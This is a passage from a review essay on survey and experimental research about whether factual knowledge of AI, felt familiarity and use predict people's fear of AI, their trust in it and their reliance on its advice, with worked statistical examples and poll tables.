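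Inattention probably doesn't explain the whole result. Most of the studies required participants to pass an attention check before starting. In the study with 26 tasks, the researchers also removed people who failed a check at the end or admitted to answering randomly, and a correlation of −.19 remained. Still, online panels are risky for studying the effects of ignorance, because inattention and ignorance look much the same on a test.

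In all seven studies, the evidence about knowledge is also correlational. Tully and colleagues measured what people knew but didn't teach them anything, so they can't show that knowing less would make Marta keener on AI. They submitted the paper in May 2024, when chatbots were less capable and fewer people used them. If awe of AI wears off with exposure, as awe tends to, the link between knowing less and being keener on AI may weaken even among people who never learn how it works.

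### Knowing where an answer comes from

Tully and colleagues addressed trust only by asking whether people agreed that companies using AI deserve as much trust as other companies, one of the statements in their receptivity measure. Fewer people agreed in countries with more AI specialists. For the reasons already given, this is weak evidence about how knowledge affects an individual's trust.

Klein-Avraham, Ston and colleagues (2026) developed a test better suited to the question in *Measuring different types and domains of AI knowledge*. They gave 26 questions to 800 Israeli adults and distinguished three types of knowledge. Content knowledge is knowing what AI is and where people encounter it. Procedural knowledge is knowing how AI systems operate and how to use them. Epistemic knowledge is knowing how AI produces its outputs and what features those outputs have as a result. The test also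 separates knowledge of the technology from knowledge of its users and of its effects on society.

The researchers found that the relationship between knowledge and trust in generative AI depends on epistemic and societal knowledge. This makes sense, since knowing that a chatbot composes a plausible answer word by word, and can do so just as fluently when the answer is false, gives Colin a reason to look up what it tells him about property tax. Knowing that a spam filter uses AI doesn't help him decide whether to believe the chatbot.

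Health advice is a good test of whether epistemic knowledge affects what people do, because a mistake can be serious. *When ignorance induces reliance* (2026), an article on health decisions in *Public Understanding of Science*, links reliance on generative AI to a lack of epistemic knowledge. A Polish study shows that this link can easily disappear.

*Mechanism Awareness and Unverified Reliance on Generative AI for Health Information* (Wójcik, Rulkiewicz and Domienik-Karłowicz, 2026) reports 3,348 valid responses from adults in Poland, 2,590 of whom had used chatbots for health questions. Three statements tested whether people understood how a chatbot produces its answers. Those who did were about as likely as others to say that they followed health advice without checking it (odds ratio 0.98, where 1 means no difference). After the researchers controlled for seven characteristics, including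 how often people used chatbots, greater understanding was associated with clearly lower odds of saying this (0.61).

An invented example shows how both results can be true. Suppose that among occasional chatbot users, 20 percent of the uninformed and 10 percent of the informed follow a chatbot's advice without checking it. Among heavy users, the figures are 50 and 35 percent. If three quarters of the informed are heavy users, compared with 30 percent of the uninformed, then about 29 percent of each will follow advice unchecked. Informed people are more careful at each level of use, but their heavier use offsets this in the overall rate.

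A doctor who wants to know which patients are likely to act on bad advice should use the first result, and would learn almost nothing by testing their knowledge. The second result, which holds use constant, comes closer to the effect of knowledge itself if heavy use teaches people how chatbots work. But if knowledge leads people to use chatbots more, holding use constant hides one of its effects. We can't tell from the survey whether use increases knowledge or knowledge increases use.

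The estimate is also rather fragile. When Wójcik and colleagues controlled for how often people used chatbots for health questions, instead of how often they used them overall, the odds ratio rose from 0.61 to 0.81. The link between understanding and caution also varied with how much people used chatbots.

How people judge an answer seemed to matter more than what they knew about its origin. Those who relied on signs of credibility such as detail, fluency and a personal tone had nearly four times the odds of ending their search once they had a convincing answer. This is partly true almost by definition, since people who find fluent answers convincing will be convinced sooner. But it suggests that someone can understand how a chatbot works and still stop searching after reading a well-written answer.

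### Knowing what can go wrong

The tests discussed so far mostly cover how AI works. People can also know facts about its harms, and that knowledge seems more likely to alarm them.

In *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) studied which AI failures people in the United States know about. They gave 960 participants scenarios in which a fictional chatbot, Waso, goes wrong. In one, the participant asks Waso for recipes to cook for a friend with a nut allergy. The 24 scenarios cover 12 kinds of failure, and eight experts helped establish which kind each scenario represents.

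Participants widely recognized failures in a chatbot's output, such as made-up facts, but were often unaware of failures that happen earlier, when developers collect data or decide how to design and release a system. We would expect this if people learn about AI's faults mainly by running into them. Colin has probably caught his chatbot inventing a school near a house he was trying to sell, but he wouldn't learn from his work whether its developer had permission to use the text it was trained on.

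Li and colleagues cite earlier work by Lee and others in which people who knew more about ChatGPT saw greater risks in it, while people who had used it tended to see its benefits. Li and colleagues did not set out to test whether people who know about more failures are more afraid, but their results suggest why knowledge and use might be linked to different views. People who use a chatbot learn about faults that they can often catch and correct, but they have to learn about its other faults from someone else.

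Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *Rethinking AI Literacy Education in Higher Education*, used training as a stand-in for knowledge. They surveyed 139 students and recent graduates, most at one American university, between November 2024 and February 2025. Of the 139, 116 studied computer science or data science, and the other 23 were in fields such as psychology, biology and game design. Participants rated their concern about 12 named risks from 1 to 5. They then read about ten uses of AI, with no risks named, and rated how risky each one was and how willing they would be to adopt it.

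Students in the AI-related fields were more concerned about the named risks, averaging about 4.0 in computer science and 3.7 in data science, compared with 3.1 in the other fields. The gap was widest for autonomous weapons, where both technical groups averaged about 4 and the others 2.7. This supports the prediction that knowing more facts about AI raises concern, although it can't show whether the courses caused the concern.

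The paper's data don't support the abstract's additional claim that students in AI fields recognized less risk in the applied scenarios. Computer science students rated the scenarios at 3.14 on average, data science students at 2.83 and other students at 3.11, and differences of this size could well be due to chance. So the paper doesn't show that future engineers who worry about AI in general overlook its dangers in practice.

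The results also varied considerably by application, which the averages don't show. Technical students saw more risk than the others in a smart-home assistant that learns its owner's habits, and less in public surveillance and medical diagnosis. The comparison group had only 23 students, so none of these individual differences is reliable.

Yu and colleagues emphasize that students rated named risks higher than the matching scenarios, which they interpret as a failure to apply what the students know. For example, concern about privacy averaged 3.98, but the smart-home assistant scored only 3.14 for risk. These questions were about different things, and a student can be very concerned about privacy yet think a particular thermostat is fairly harmless, so the lower rating need not be a mistake.

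Students in AI fields were also considerably more willing to adopt the systems, and field of study accounted for about 13 percent of the variation in willingness. This seems to contradict Tully and colleagues' finding that more knowledgeable undergraduates were less willing to use AI. Part of the explanation must be that people who like AI choose to study it. The tasks also differed, as most of the scenarios involved processing data in areas such as banking, manufacturing and diagnosis, while Tully and colleagues' undergraduates were considering AI for poems and essays. Tully and colleagues also found that people who knew more were keener on AI for tasks that need no human qualities.

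### Different facts, different judgments

Factual knowledge may reduce or increase fear of AI, depending on which facts people learn. People who know more about what AI is and how it works tend to be slightly less afraid of large-scale threats to humanity, though the best evidence for this comes from a single study. Training that covers specific harms from AI is associated with more concern about those harms, at least among students who chose the subject.

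Facts about how AI produces its answers and how it affects society seem to be the ones that matter for trust. Knowing them plausibly lowers trust, but the evidence for this is more limited than the evidence on fear. It relies on the Polish result, which appears only when we compare people who use chatbots about equally often.

Tully and colleagues divided their tests into technical questions and questions about limits and ethics, and people who did better on either kind were less receptive to AI. In the 17-question test, the link was clearer for the seven questions about limits and ethics than for the ten technical ones. The division is loose, since the question about time travel counts as one about limits, but the difference is a reason not to treat factual knowledge of AI as a single quantity. Someone who learns how a language model predicts the next word and how its developer obtained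 its training text could easily become less afraid that AI will turn against humanity and more suspicious of the developer.

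## Do people who feel familiar with AI see less danger in it?

The psychometric account predicts that people like Colin, who feel familiar with AI, will see less danger in it. Studies have found conflicting results, partly because some researchers and pollsters count people as "familiar" with AI if they feel they understand it, others if they have heard a lot about it, and others if they use it.

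A person may have heard a lot about AI but seldom use a chatbot and rate their understanding of AI at 2 out of 7. Similar combinations are common. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a June and July survey of 1,320 US adults. Among those who had not used AI in the past month, 53 percent had heard at least a moderate amount about it.

The wording of the question also affects how many people count as familiar with AI. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), 70 percent of Americans call themselves somewhat or extremely knowledgeable about AI, but in Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), only 45 percent say they know a good amount or a great deal about it.

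### Feeling familiar

*Between AI fear and digital agency* (Barisione, Rama and Marolla, 2025) provides the clearest support for the psychometric prediction. It reports an online survey of 1,800 people about the risk that generative AI will blur the line between real and synthetic content, spread misinformation and weaken democracy. Tech-savvy people and social media users saw less risk, while people unfamiliar with generative AI were more fearful.

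The researchers also drew participants' attention to political content made with AI. This raised concern, especially among people less familiar with AI, even though they already tended to be more worried. One possible reason is that people who feel familiar with AI have firmer views, which a single reminder is less likely to change. They may also have already taken fake political content into account.

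However, the study covers much more than the feeling of understanding AI. Someone can use social media without using AI, or be good with technology in general without feeling that she understands a chatbot. Barisione and colleagues suggest that tech-savvy people may underestimate the threat through overconfidence and that less experienced people may overestimate it, but a difference between the two groups can't show which is closer to the truth.

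A larger Dutch study measured felt familiarity more directly and found a slight link in the opposite direction. Westerbeek, de León and van Weert (2026), in *Public perceptions of AI-driven decision-making in healthcare*, analyzed answers from 3,915 members of a nationally representative panel. Respondents rated from 1 to 7 how familiar they were with generative AI, ChatGPT, deepfakes, algorithms and chatbots. In a separate question, they reported how often they consulted chatbots about their health. The study's measure of "AI literacy" is also a self-rating, with statements about skills such as noticing when a website uses AI to tailor its content.

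People who felt more familiar with AI were slightly more likely to agree that more automated decision-making in healthcare would be risky (a standardized coefficient of .068). A person one standard deviation above average in familiarity would be expected to rate the risk only about a tenth of a point higher on a seven-point scale. People who consulted chatbots about their health were less likely to agree (−.106), and self-rated literacy made no reliable difference (−.017).

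People who felt more familiar with AI also expected automated decisions to be more helpful (.184) and fairer (.081). This doesn't fit well with the idea that familiarity only strengthens existing views. The average respondent doubted that such decisions would be helpful or fair, so stronger views should have meant more doubt. A habit of agreeing with every statement could explain all three results, but the self-rated literacy statements used the same agree-disagree scale, so that habit should have produced a similar link between literacy and risk.

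Westerbeek and colleagues think familiarity may make people more aware of both the benefits and the limits of AI. Their choice of topics may also have contributed. People probably know about deepfakes mainly from stories of fraud and fake news, so those who feel familiar with them could easily also see more risk.

These estimates hold chatbot use constant, so, as in the study by Wójcik and colleagues, they could miss an effect of familiarity that works through use. The overall relationship between familiarity and perceived risk could therefore be weaker than .068, or negative. Very few respondents consulted chatbots about their health; the average was 1.33 on a scale where 1 means never.

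In a 2025 survey of 330 health professionals, Garski and Walkowiak (2026, *The anatomy of AI implementation skepticism in Polish healthcare*) found no reliable relationship between how respondents rated their own knowledge of AI and how serious they thought various obstacles to adopting it were, such as legal problems and a lack of skilled staff. The strongest reported correlation was −.079 (p = .153). By our calculation, the data are compatible with a correlation from about −.19 to .03, so the survey could have missed a weak tendency for people who feel more knowledgeable to see these obstacles as less serious.

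The Polish survey is also only indirectly about danger. A nurse could think her hospital has nobody to run an AI system without thinking the system would harm patients. The respondents weren't a random sample either, since the researchers recruited some of them through other participants.

Garski and Walkowiak then interviewed 13 senior managers to find out why self-rated knowledge made so little difference. One manager said that people become more critical of AI as they learn about it. Another said that doctors rate their knowledge highly but know about as much as they would learn from a popular-science article. The researchers conclude that caution among real experts and inflated ratings among everyone else may hide any relationship. This is plausible, but nobody tested what the respondents knew.

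### Concern by knowledge, awareness and use

We can compare these kinds of familiarity using several American polls. Quinnipiac asked 1,397 adults in March 2026 how much they felt they knew about AI. Pew Research Center asked 5,119 adults in February 2026 how much they had heard or read about it. Annenberg asked about use, as did NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026), based on a survey of 1,090 adults in November 2025. The last column lists percentages in the same order as the groups.

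| Poll | Groups, from most familiar to least | Negative view | Percent who hold it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Feel they know a great deal, a good amount, just some, hardly anything | Very concerned about AI | 50, 39, 35, 31 |
| Same | Same | AI will do more harm than good in daily life | 54, 53, 55, 61 |
| Pew Research Center | Have heard a lot, a little, nothing | AI will be bad for society | 39, 41, 25 |
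| NORC | Use AI in private life daily, weekly, occasionally, never | AI will make society worse | 31, 47, 63, 65 |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | Heavy users, light users, non-users | AI will be bad for the US | 29, 40, 54 |
| Same | Same | AI will be bad for jobs | 57, 59, 58 |
| Same | Same | AI will be bad for privacy and data security | 69, 69, 68 |

People who use AI more are clearly less pessimistic about its overall effect. Having heard a lot about AI makes almost no difference to pessimism, and people who feel they know a great deal about it are the most likely to be very concerned. The effect of "familiarity" therefore depends on whether people are asked how much they use AI, how much they have heard about it, or how much they feel they know.

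The low figure for people who have heard nothing about AI is misleading. This group had only 127 respondents, and half were unsure what AI would do to society. Among respondents who were not unsure, about 43 percent of those who have heard a lot about AI hold a negative view, compared with 48 percent of those who have heard a little and 51 percent of those who have heard nothing. The last figure is based on about 60 people.

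The Quinnipiac results give some support to the idea that felt familiarity makes views stronger. People who feel they know a great deal about AI are more likely than those who feel they know a good amount to be very excited about it (12 percent versus 7), but also more likely to be not excited at all (36 versus 24). Only about 200 respondents felt they knew a great deal, so the smaller difference could be due to chance. Some respondents may also choose both "a great deal" and "very concerned" because they prefer emphatic answers.

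When asked whether they feel worried about AI, frequent users answer much like adults overall. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that half of US adults described themselves as worried about AI in the summer of 2026, as did 48 percent of daily users. The survey of 5,154 people also tested factual knowledge, which helps in comparing factual knowledge with felt familiarity in the same people.

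Outside the United States, people who have heard more about AI are often more enthusiastic. Poushter, Fagan and Corichi (2025), in *Concern and excitement about AI*, report on spring 2025 surveys in 25 countries. In South Korea, 39 percent of people who had heard a lot about AI were more excited than concerned, compared with 19 percent of those who had heard a little. In Greece, 20 percent of people online almost constantly were more concerned than excited, compared with 52 percent of those online less.

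Age probably explains much of the Greek difference. Among Greeks aged 50 and over, 59 percent were mainly concerned, compared with 18 percent of those under 35. Younger people presumably also spend more time online. But age can't explain why American users are less pessimistic than non-users, since young Americans are the most pessimistic.

Frequent users of AI are much more likely to trust the information it gives them. In the NORC survey, 80 percent of daily users had at least some trust in information from AI, compared with 20 percent of people who never used it. Frequent users may also trust AI companies more. In Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026), 44 percent of daily users said they would trust the head of an AI company over their member of Congress on AI regulation, while 34 percent would trust the member of Congress. Among all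 adults, 26 percent chose the company head and 34 percent chose the member of Congress.

Feeling informed does not have the same effect on trust in the people behind AI. In the Quinnipiac poll, 64 percent of those who felt they knew a great deal about AI thought the people leading its development did not represent their interests. Only 29 percent of those who felt they knew hardly anything agreed, mostly because 69 percent of them were unable to say.

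### Less danger or more benefit?

Using AI might make people calmer about it by giving them a sense of control, since they decide what to ask a chatbot, correct its mistakes and can close the window whenever they like. They may also grow used to it, as each uneventful day with a chatbot makes disaster seem less likely. Users also see benefits that non-users only hear about, which may make the risks seem more worth taking.

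The Annenberg results suggest that control can explain only part of the difference. Colin can reread a listing before he posts it, but he can't control whether his agency replaces him with software. This fits the finding that heavy users are as pessimistic about jobs as non-users. But heavy users are less pessimistic about children's safety online (55 percent expect a negative effect, compared with 66 percent of non-users), even though an adult's skill with a chatbot does little to protect children.

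Heavy users of AI are no less pessimistic about privacy than non-users, even though people who type personal details into a chatbot every day seldom see anything bad come of it. They may recognize that a company could misuse their data without their noticing, so not having seen any harm would do little to reassure them.

There is better evidence that people who feel familiar with AI see more benefit in it. Among heavy users, 44 percent expect AI to be good for education, compared with 14 percent of non-users. In the Pew survey, 29 percent of people who had heard a lot about AI expected it to benefit them personally, compared with 17 percent of those who had heard a little, but 31 percent of both groups expected it to harm them. The Dutch study also linked familiarity more strongly to perceived helpfulness than to anything else it measured.

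When pollsters ask whether AI will be good or bad for the country, people's answers combine their judgments of its benefits and its dangers. Someone who expects more benefit can therefore answer more favorably without seeing any less danger. The lower pessimism of AI users may reflect the benefits they expect more than the risks they perceive.

*What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025) reviewed research from before the current wave of polls. It similarly found that people who understand more about AI are often more optimistic, but can also be more concerned about particular risks or uses.

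Seeing AI's benefits firsthand can't fully explain heavy users' optimism either. In Annenberg's earlier survey, from February and March 2026, 72 percent of heavy users expected AI to be good for medical research, compared with 31 percent of non-users, though few people see AI make medical discoveries in their own chats. Some heavy users may be enthusiastic about AI in general, and may have been before they started using it.

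### Who chooses to use AI

Most of the evidence on use is open to the objection that people's opinions of AI affect whether they use it. People who like AI may choose to use it and come to feel familiar with it, while people who fear it stay away and remain unfamiliar. Users would then be more optimistic than non-users even if using AI never changed anyone's mind.

Non-users' explanations support this objection. Verasight's *2026 Predictions Report* found that 22 percent of US adults never use AI tools. When asked why, with more than one answer allowed, 48 percent of these non-users said they had not yet found a use for AI, 37 percent said they did not trust it, and 29 percent said they were concerned about its effect on society. In the Pew survey, non-users most often named lack of interest as a major reason for avoiding chatbots, followed by worries about privacy and accuracy. Fewer than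 a third said not knowing how to use them was a major reason.

People's choices about whether to use AI could explain a large part of the gap, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose that 29 of every 100 non-users in the Annenberg survey avoid AI because they worry about society, and that all of them expect it to be bad for the country. That leaves 71 non-users, of whom 25 (35 percent) are pessimistic. This is between the figures for heavy users (29 percent) and light users (40 percent). The calculation combines two polls and overcorrects, because some worried people would have no use for AI anyway.

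Income may also affect both use and opinion. In the Quinnipiac poll, 62 percent of workers in households earning over $200,000 used AI in their jobs, compared with 11 percent in households earning under $50,000. People in the richest households were less likely to expect AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives (41 percent versus 60). People with well-paid jobs and savings may have less to fear from AI, whether or not they use it.

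The objection applies less to having heard about AI, because people can hardly avoid news about it. In the Pew results, people who have heard a lot about AI are more often optimistic than people who have heard less, but almost as often pessimistic, so there is little evidence that exposure alone makes AI seem less dangerous. A better comparison would be between people whose jobs require them to use AI and similar workers whose jobs don't. In the Rutgers survey, 31 percent of employed adults said their jobs required it. Experiments that give people AI to use can avoid the problem altogether.

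### Rising use and persistent concern

Concern about AI has risen as AI has spread, although we might expect it to fall if familiarity makes people calmer. Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* shows that the share of US adults who were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life was 37 percent in 2021 and 38 percent in 2022. It jumped to 52 percent in 2023 and has stayed between 50 and 52 percent since. Over the whole period, the share who were more excited than concerned fell from 18 to 9 percent.

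Meanwhile, the share of people who had heard a lot about AI rose from 26 percent in December 2022 to 48 percent in February 2026. The share who used ChatGPT more than doubled between 2023 and 2026, to 44 percent. Concern rose sharply soon after ChatGPT appeared, then held steady while millions more people began to use it.

Other polls show concern rising more recently. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the share of Americans in Quinnipiac's polls who had used AI to research a topic rose from 37 to 51 percent, and the share who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44 to 55 percent. According to Rutgers, the share who had used a major AI tool rose from 50 to 72 percent between late 2024 and summer 2026, and the share who were angry about AI rose from 19 to 30 percent.

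Gallup's results are less steady. The share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40 percent in 2023 to 31 percent in 2025, then rose to 39 percent in 2026. Among adults under 30, the share rose from 27 percent in 2024 to 47 percent in 2026, although people in every age group said they had become more familiar with AI.

Using AI could still make people less worried despite these trends, because even a strong effect would change the national average slowly. Suppose that people who start using AI adopt the opinions of the group they join. In NORC's surveys, the share of adults who never used AI in their private lives fell from 51 percent in April 2025 to 38 percent in November. If we apply each group's November opinions to the April mix of users and non-users, 58 percent of adults would expect AI to make society worse. With the November mix, the figure is 55 percent,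 and a few months of bad news could easily cancel out that three-point fall.

The effect should be easier to see over a longer period. On the same assumption, going from no use to the November 2025 level would lower pessimism by about ten points. But events such as layoffs can worry users and non-users alike, so average pessimism can rise even while users remain less worried than non-users. AI has also improved, so a person who gave her opinion in 2022 was judging much weaker systems than the ones she uses now.

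The membership of the groups also changes. Imagine 100 people, of whom 20 use AI and 80 don't. Four of the users are worried (20 percent), as are 56 of the non-users (70 percent). Then 30 non-users, half of them worried, have to start using AI at work. There are now 50 users, of whom 19 are worried (38 percent), and 50 non-users, of whom 41 are worried (82 percent). The share of worried people has risen in both groups, although nobody has changed their mind and the total number of worried people is still 60.

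Researchers can avoid this problem by following the same people over time. Annenberg's team interviewed 1,241 adults in early 2026 and again that summer, and found no reliable change in how many expected AI to be bad for the country. The published results don't separate out people who started using AI between interviews, so they can't show whether starting to use it made anyone less worried.

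## What does each predict when both are measured in the same people?

Most of the AI studies described so far measured either factual knowledge or felt familiarity. Comparing the two across studies is unreliable because the studies also differ in country, year and question wording. A direct test requires the same people to take a quiz, rate their own understanding and say how dangerous they think AI is. Few researchers are known to have run such a test for AI, and their results conflict.

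### Separating the two effects

Suppose a researcher has all three measures and expresses each in standard deviations from its average. If K is the test score and S the self-rating, she can estimate

fear = b₁K + b₂S + b₃(K × S).

This regression adds a product term to the one recommended earlier for studying overconfidence. The coefficient b₁ is the effect of knowledge among people with an average self-rating, and it will be negative if knowledge calms people and positive if it alarms them. The coefficient b₂ is the effect of felt familiarity among people with an average test score, and it will be negative if familiarity calms them.

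The product's coefficient, b₃, shows whether the effect of knowledge or felt familiarity depends on the level of the other. If b₂ is −.25 and b₃ is −.10, an extra standard deviation of felt familiarity goes with .35 less fear among people one standard deviation above average in knowledge, but only .15 less among people one standard deviation below. The attitude-strength model from GM food research predicts an interaction like this, because in that model knowledge affects which side people take and felt familiarity affects how firmly they take it.

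If we leave the product out, b₁ and b₂ depend on just three correlations. Let k be the correlation between knowledge and fear, s the correlation between felt familiarity and fear, and c the correlation between knowledge and felt familiarity. Then

b₁ = (k − sc) / (1 − c²) and b₂ = (s − kc) / (1 − c²).

The table shows how the separate effects of knowledge and felt familiarity would change with c if knowledge correlated with fear at −.10 and felt familiarity at −.25.

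| Correlation between knowledge and felt familiarity | Effect of knowledge | Effect of felt familiarity |
|---|---|---|
| .05 (about the average in the German-language studies of AI) | −.09 | −.25 |
| .24 (the highest figure among the Taiwanese teachers) | −.04 | −.24 |
| .40 | .00 | −.25 |
| .47 (UK adults on science) | .02 | −.26 |

When the correlation is .40, knowledge has no separate effect (b₁ = 0). People who know more are still less afraid on average, but only because they also tend to feel more familiar with AI. If learning about AI makes people feel familiar with it, and feeling familiar calms them, a course could still reduce fear.

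When knowledge and felt familiarity correlate at .05, the effect of each on risk judgments, controlling for the other, is almost the same as its simple correlation with those judgments. If the two are nearly unrelated for AI, an effect found in an earlier study that measured only one of them is seldom due to the other.

Detecting small effects also requires large samples. If knowledge and familiarity correlate at .05, a study would need roughly 950 people for an 80 percent chance of detecting the knowledge effect of −.09, and roughly 3,000 for the same chance of detecting an interaction between the two of .05 or −.05.

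### Knowledge and confidence in Tübingen

Psychologists in Tübingen, Germany, have worked on this question since 2020. Their project outline, IWM's *Psychological determinants of risk perception about Artificial Intelligence*, suggests that laypeople may avoid AI because they know little about it and feel uncertain. It also suggests that experts may think they can control the risks and may have a motive to play them down. The group therefore does not assume that the calmer person is the better judge, and one aim of the project is to prevent "risk-blindness".

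*An artificial intelligence perspective* (Said, Potinteu and colleagues, 2023) examined how knowledge and confidence shape people's perception of AI's risks and benefits. *The Influence of Medical and AI Knowledge on Risk and Benefit Perceptions*, a later paper by Said, Schumacher and Huff, summarized research on AI knowledge as showing that people who know more see less risk, even when risks and benefits are balanced. If the two really were balanced, greater accuracy alone does not explain why more knowledgeable people saw less risk.

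The follow-up covered medical AI and had 750 participants: 544 laypeople, 66 medical experts, 11 AI experts and 129 current or former AI students. Participants who knew more about AI saw less risk and more benefit in its medical uses, as did those who said they knew more.

However, the mix of participants makes it hard to tell the two effects apart. Almost a fifth of them had studied AI or were experts in it, and such people usually score higher on the test and rate themselves higher than laypeople do. If they averaged 1.5 standard deviations above laypeople on both measures, test scores and self-ratings would correlate at about .25 in the whole sample, even if the two were unrelated within each group. In the invented example, a correlation of that size cut the effect of knowledge by more than half. Both findings may therefore partly reflect that people who chose to study AI think well of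 it.

The AI experts saw less benefit in medical AI than the students and laypeople did, but there were only 11 experts, too few to establish this as an exception.

In contrast, participants with more medical expertise saw more risk in medical AI, as did those who rated their own expertise highly. A radiologist knows what happens to a patient whose tumor is missed, even if she doesn't know how the software works. Studies of knowledge and AI risk seldom measure this kind of knowledge, but it may matter a great deal when people judge AI in their own profession.

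Another study from the group measured both knowledge and familiarity, but its outcome was willingness to use AI. Potinteu, in *Use Intention of AI Applications*, asked 450 people about AI in health, elder care, driving, data processing and art. People who knew more about AI were more willing to use it, and knowledge improved the prediction beyond trust and familiarity. People who saw less risk were also more willing. Similarly, Schwesig, Brich and colleagues (2023) had found in *Using artificial intelligence (AI)?* that people with a more favorable view of AI's risks and opportunities were more likely to say they would use it.

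Potinteu's result conflicts with Tully and colleagues' finding that people who know more about AI are usually less receptive to it. The choice of tasks may explain part of the difference, because Tully and colleagues found the reverse for tasks that need no human qualities. Data processing fits that description, and perhaps driving does too. Art also fits the explanation, as it was the only one of the five fields in which Potinteu's new measures, including knowledge, were not the best predictors. But elder care fits it badly, because few tasks seem to need human qualities more.

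### Two surveys of medical AI in China

The clearest published figures come from a study from China, *Diversity in people's reluctance to use medical artificial intelligence* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2022), which surveyed 328 people and then another 388. Participants answered three multiple-choice questions about medical AI and rated their own understanding on three more, such as how well they felt they understood what an algorithm considers when making a medical decision. Eight statements, including "I find medical Artificial Intelligence sinister", measured negative attitudes, and another five measured willingness to use medical AI.

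Test scores and self-ratings were unrelated, with correlations of .05 in the first survey and −.02 in the second. This agrees with the German-language results. Wang and colleagues nevertheless describe the two kinds of knowledge as "consistent" in their discussion. Putting their published correlations into the formula above gives the separate effect of each kind.

| Outcome | Survey | Effect of test score | Effect of self-rating |
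|---|---|---|---|
| Negative attitudes | First | .17 | .02 |
| Negative attitudes | Second | .06 | −.14 |
| Willingness to use | First | −.01 | .45 |
| Willingness to use | Second | −.01 | .40 |

Felt familiarity strongly predicted willingness to use medical AI in both surveys, but test scores did not predict it at all. We would expect Colin to be much more willing than Marta to let an algorithm manage his health, and his low score to make no difference. A habit of choosing high numbers on rating scales can't explain this well, because it would also have raised the negative-attitude scores of people who rated their familiarity highly.

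The results for negative attitudes are less consistent. In the pooled surveys, people with higher test scores had slightly more negative attitudes (correlation .11, 95 percent interval .04 to .18). This supports the prediction that knowing more facts alarms people, and contradicts the Tübingen results. People who felt more familiar with AI had less negative attitudes in the second survey but not in the first, and the difference between the surveys is larger than chance would usually produce.

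These figures have several limitations. A test of only three questions probably understates the effects of knowledge. Participants were on average about 30 years old and had almost 16 years of education, so they don't represent the Chinese public. Wang and colleagues published the paper in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT appeared. People can also call medical AI sinister without judging its harms likely. The second survey included questions about perceived risk and trust, but Wang and colleagues related the answers to types of people instead of to the two kinds of knowledge.

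Those types came from a clustering method. In both surveys, most people had a favorable view of medical AI and wanted to use it. A second group was lukewarm and reluctant to use it. The third and smallest group, with 45 people in the first survey and 31 in the second, was strongly negative about medical AI but still fairly willing to use it. Wang and colleagues describe this group as high in both kinds of knowledge.

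In the first survey, the negative group averaged 1.51 correct answers and the favorable group averaged 1.10. In the second, the averages were 1.58 and 1.45, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and the negative group rated its own understanding slightly lower than the favorable group did. So the second survey confirms that some people dislike medical AI and would use it anyway, but not that they are well informed.

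Wang and colleagues suggest that policymakers who want people to adopt medical AI should improve the public's knowledge, "especially their subjective knowledge". The correlations make this approach look effective, but it would mean encouraging patients to feel that they understand an algorithm, in a population where that feeling is unrelated to actual understanding.

### Advice from an algorithm

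The largest experiment to measure knowledge, familiarity and use together was about military decisions. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) studied automation bias, which means accepting a machine's advice when one's own judgment or other evidence should have overruled it. They recruited about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan.

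Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each belonged to their own country's military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they completed ten timed rounds in which the aircraft were partly hidden. In most rounds they then received advice from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could keep or change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether the advice was right, and whether the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in training.

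The researchers measured people's background in AI by combining three scores into an index from 0 to 1. Knowledge, measured with two quiz questions, made up a fifth of the index, and familiarity and experience made up two fifths each. The table shows the percentage of rounds in which their statistical models predict that people would change their answer after advice from an algorithm.

| Measure | At the lowest level | At the peak | At the highest level |
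|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 22 | 25 | 16 |
| Familiarity | 19 | 29 | 22 |
| Experience | 20 | 25 | 18 |
| Combined index | 20 | 25 | 16 |

Horowitz and Kahn see a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect here. On their account, people with no background in AI are wary of it, people with a little background think they understand it and rely on it too much, and people with a lot of background know when to check it.

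The evidence for this account is weaker than the curves suggest, because the falling part of the combined curve depends on few people. We calculate from the published coefficients that the curve peaks at an index score of about .42, but three quarters of participants scored below about .31. The 16 percent figure appears to be the prediction for a score of 1, which nobody reached. For the highest scores in the sample, a little under .90, the prediction is about 19 percent, almost the same as for people with no background. The high end of the knowledge curve also depends on few people, since only 25 of 9,016 participants answered both quiz questions fully.

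Changing one's answer is also not a bias in itself, since someone who has misidentified an aircraft and receives correct advice should change her mind. Horowitz and Kahn report that, among people who had done badly in practice, those with more background in AI used its advice more accurately, with accuracy rising from around 50 to nearly 70 percent. People at the two ends of the curve may therefore change their answers equally often but with different results.

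A more basic problem with the Dunning-Kruger explanation is that nobody asked participants how well they understood AI. "Familiarity" in this experiment meant exposure, such as having heard about AI from friends or read about it in the news. Without a self-rating, the experiment can't show that the people who relied most on the algorithm were overconfident.

### What a single index hides

The three parts of the index don't match their names very well. The experience score counted programming and the use of applications that the person also recognized as AI. Someone who translates emails every day without realizing that the translator uses AI would get no credit for it, so the score partly measures knowledge. The familiarity question, as worded in the questionnaire for a later version of the experiment, counted formal education in AI, which probably also reflects knowledge.

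Combining the components into one index would lose information even if each were measured perfectly. Suppose Marta gets full marks for knowledge, .25 for familiarity and .20 for experience, while Colin gets 0, .25 and .70. With Horowitz and Kahn's weights, both score .38 on the index, so the analysis would not distinguish between them. With equal weights, Marta would score .48 and Colin .32, so whether she has more "background" than he does depends on the weights.

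Combining test scores and self-ratings into one index can also make an effect of felt understanding look like an effect of knowledge. If Wang and colleagues had averaged the two with equal weight, the index would have correlated with willingness to use medical AI at about .32 in their first survey and .27 in their second. They might reasonably have concluded that people who know more about medical AI are keener to use it, when all of the relationship came from how well people felt they understood it.

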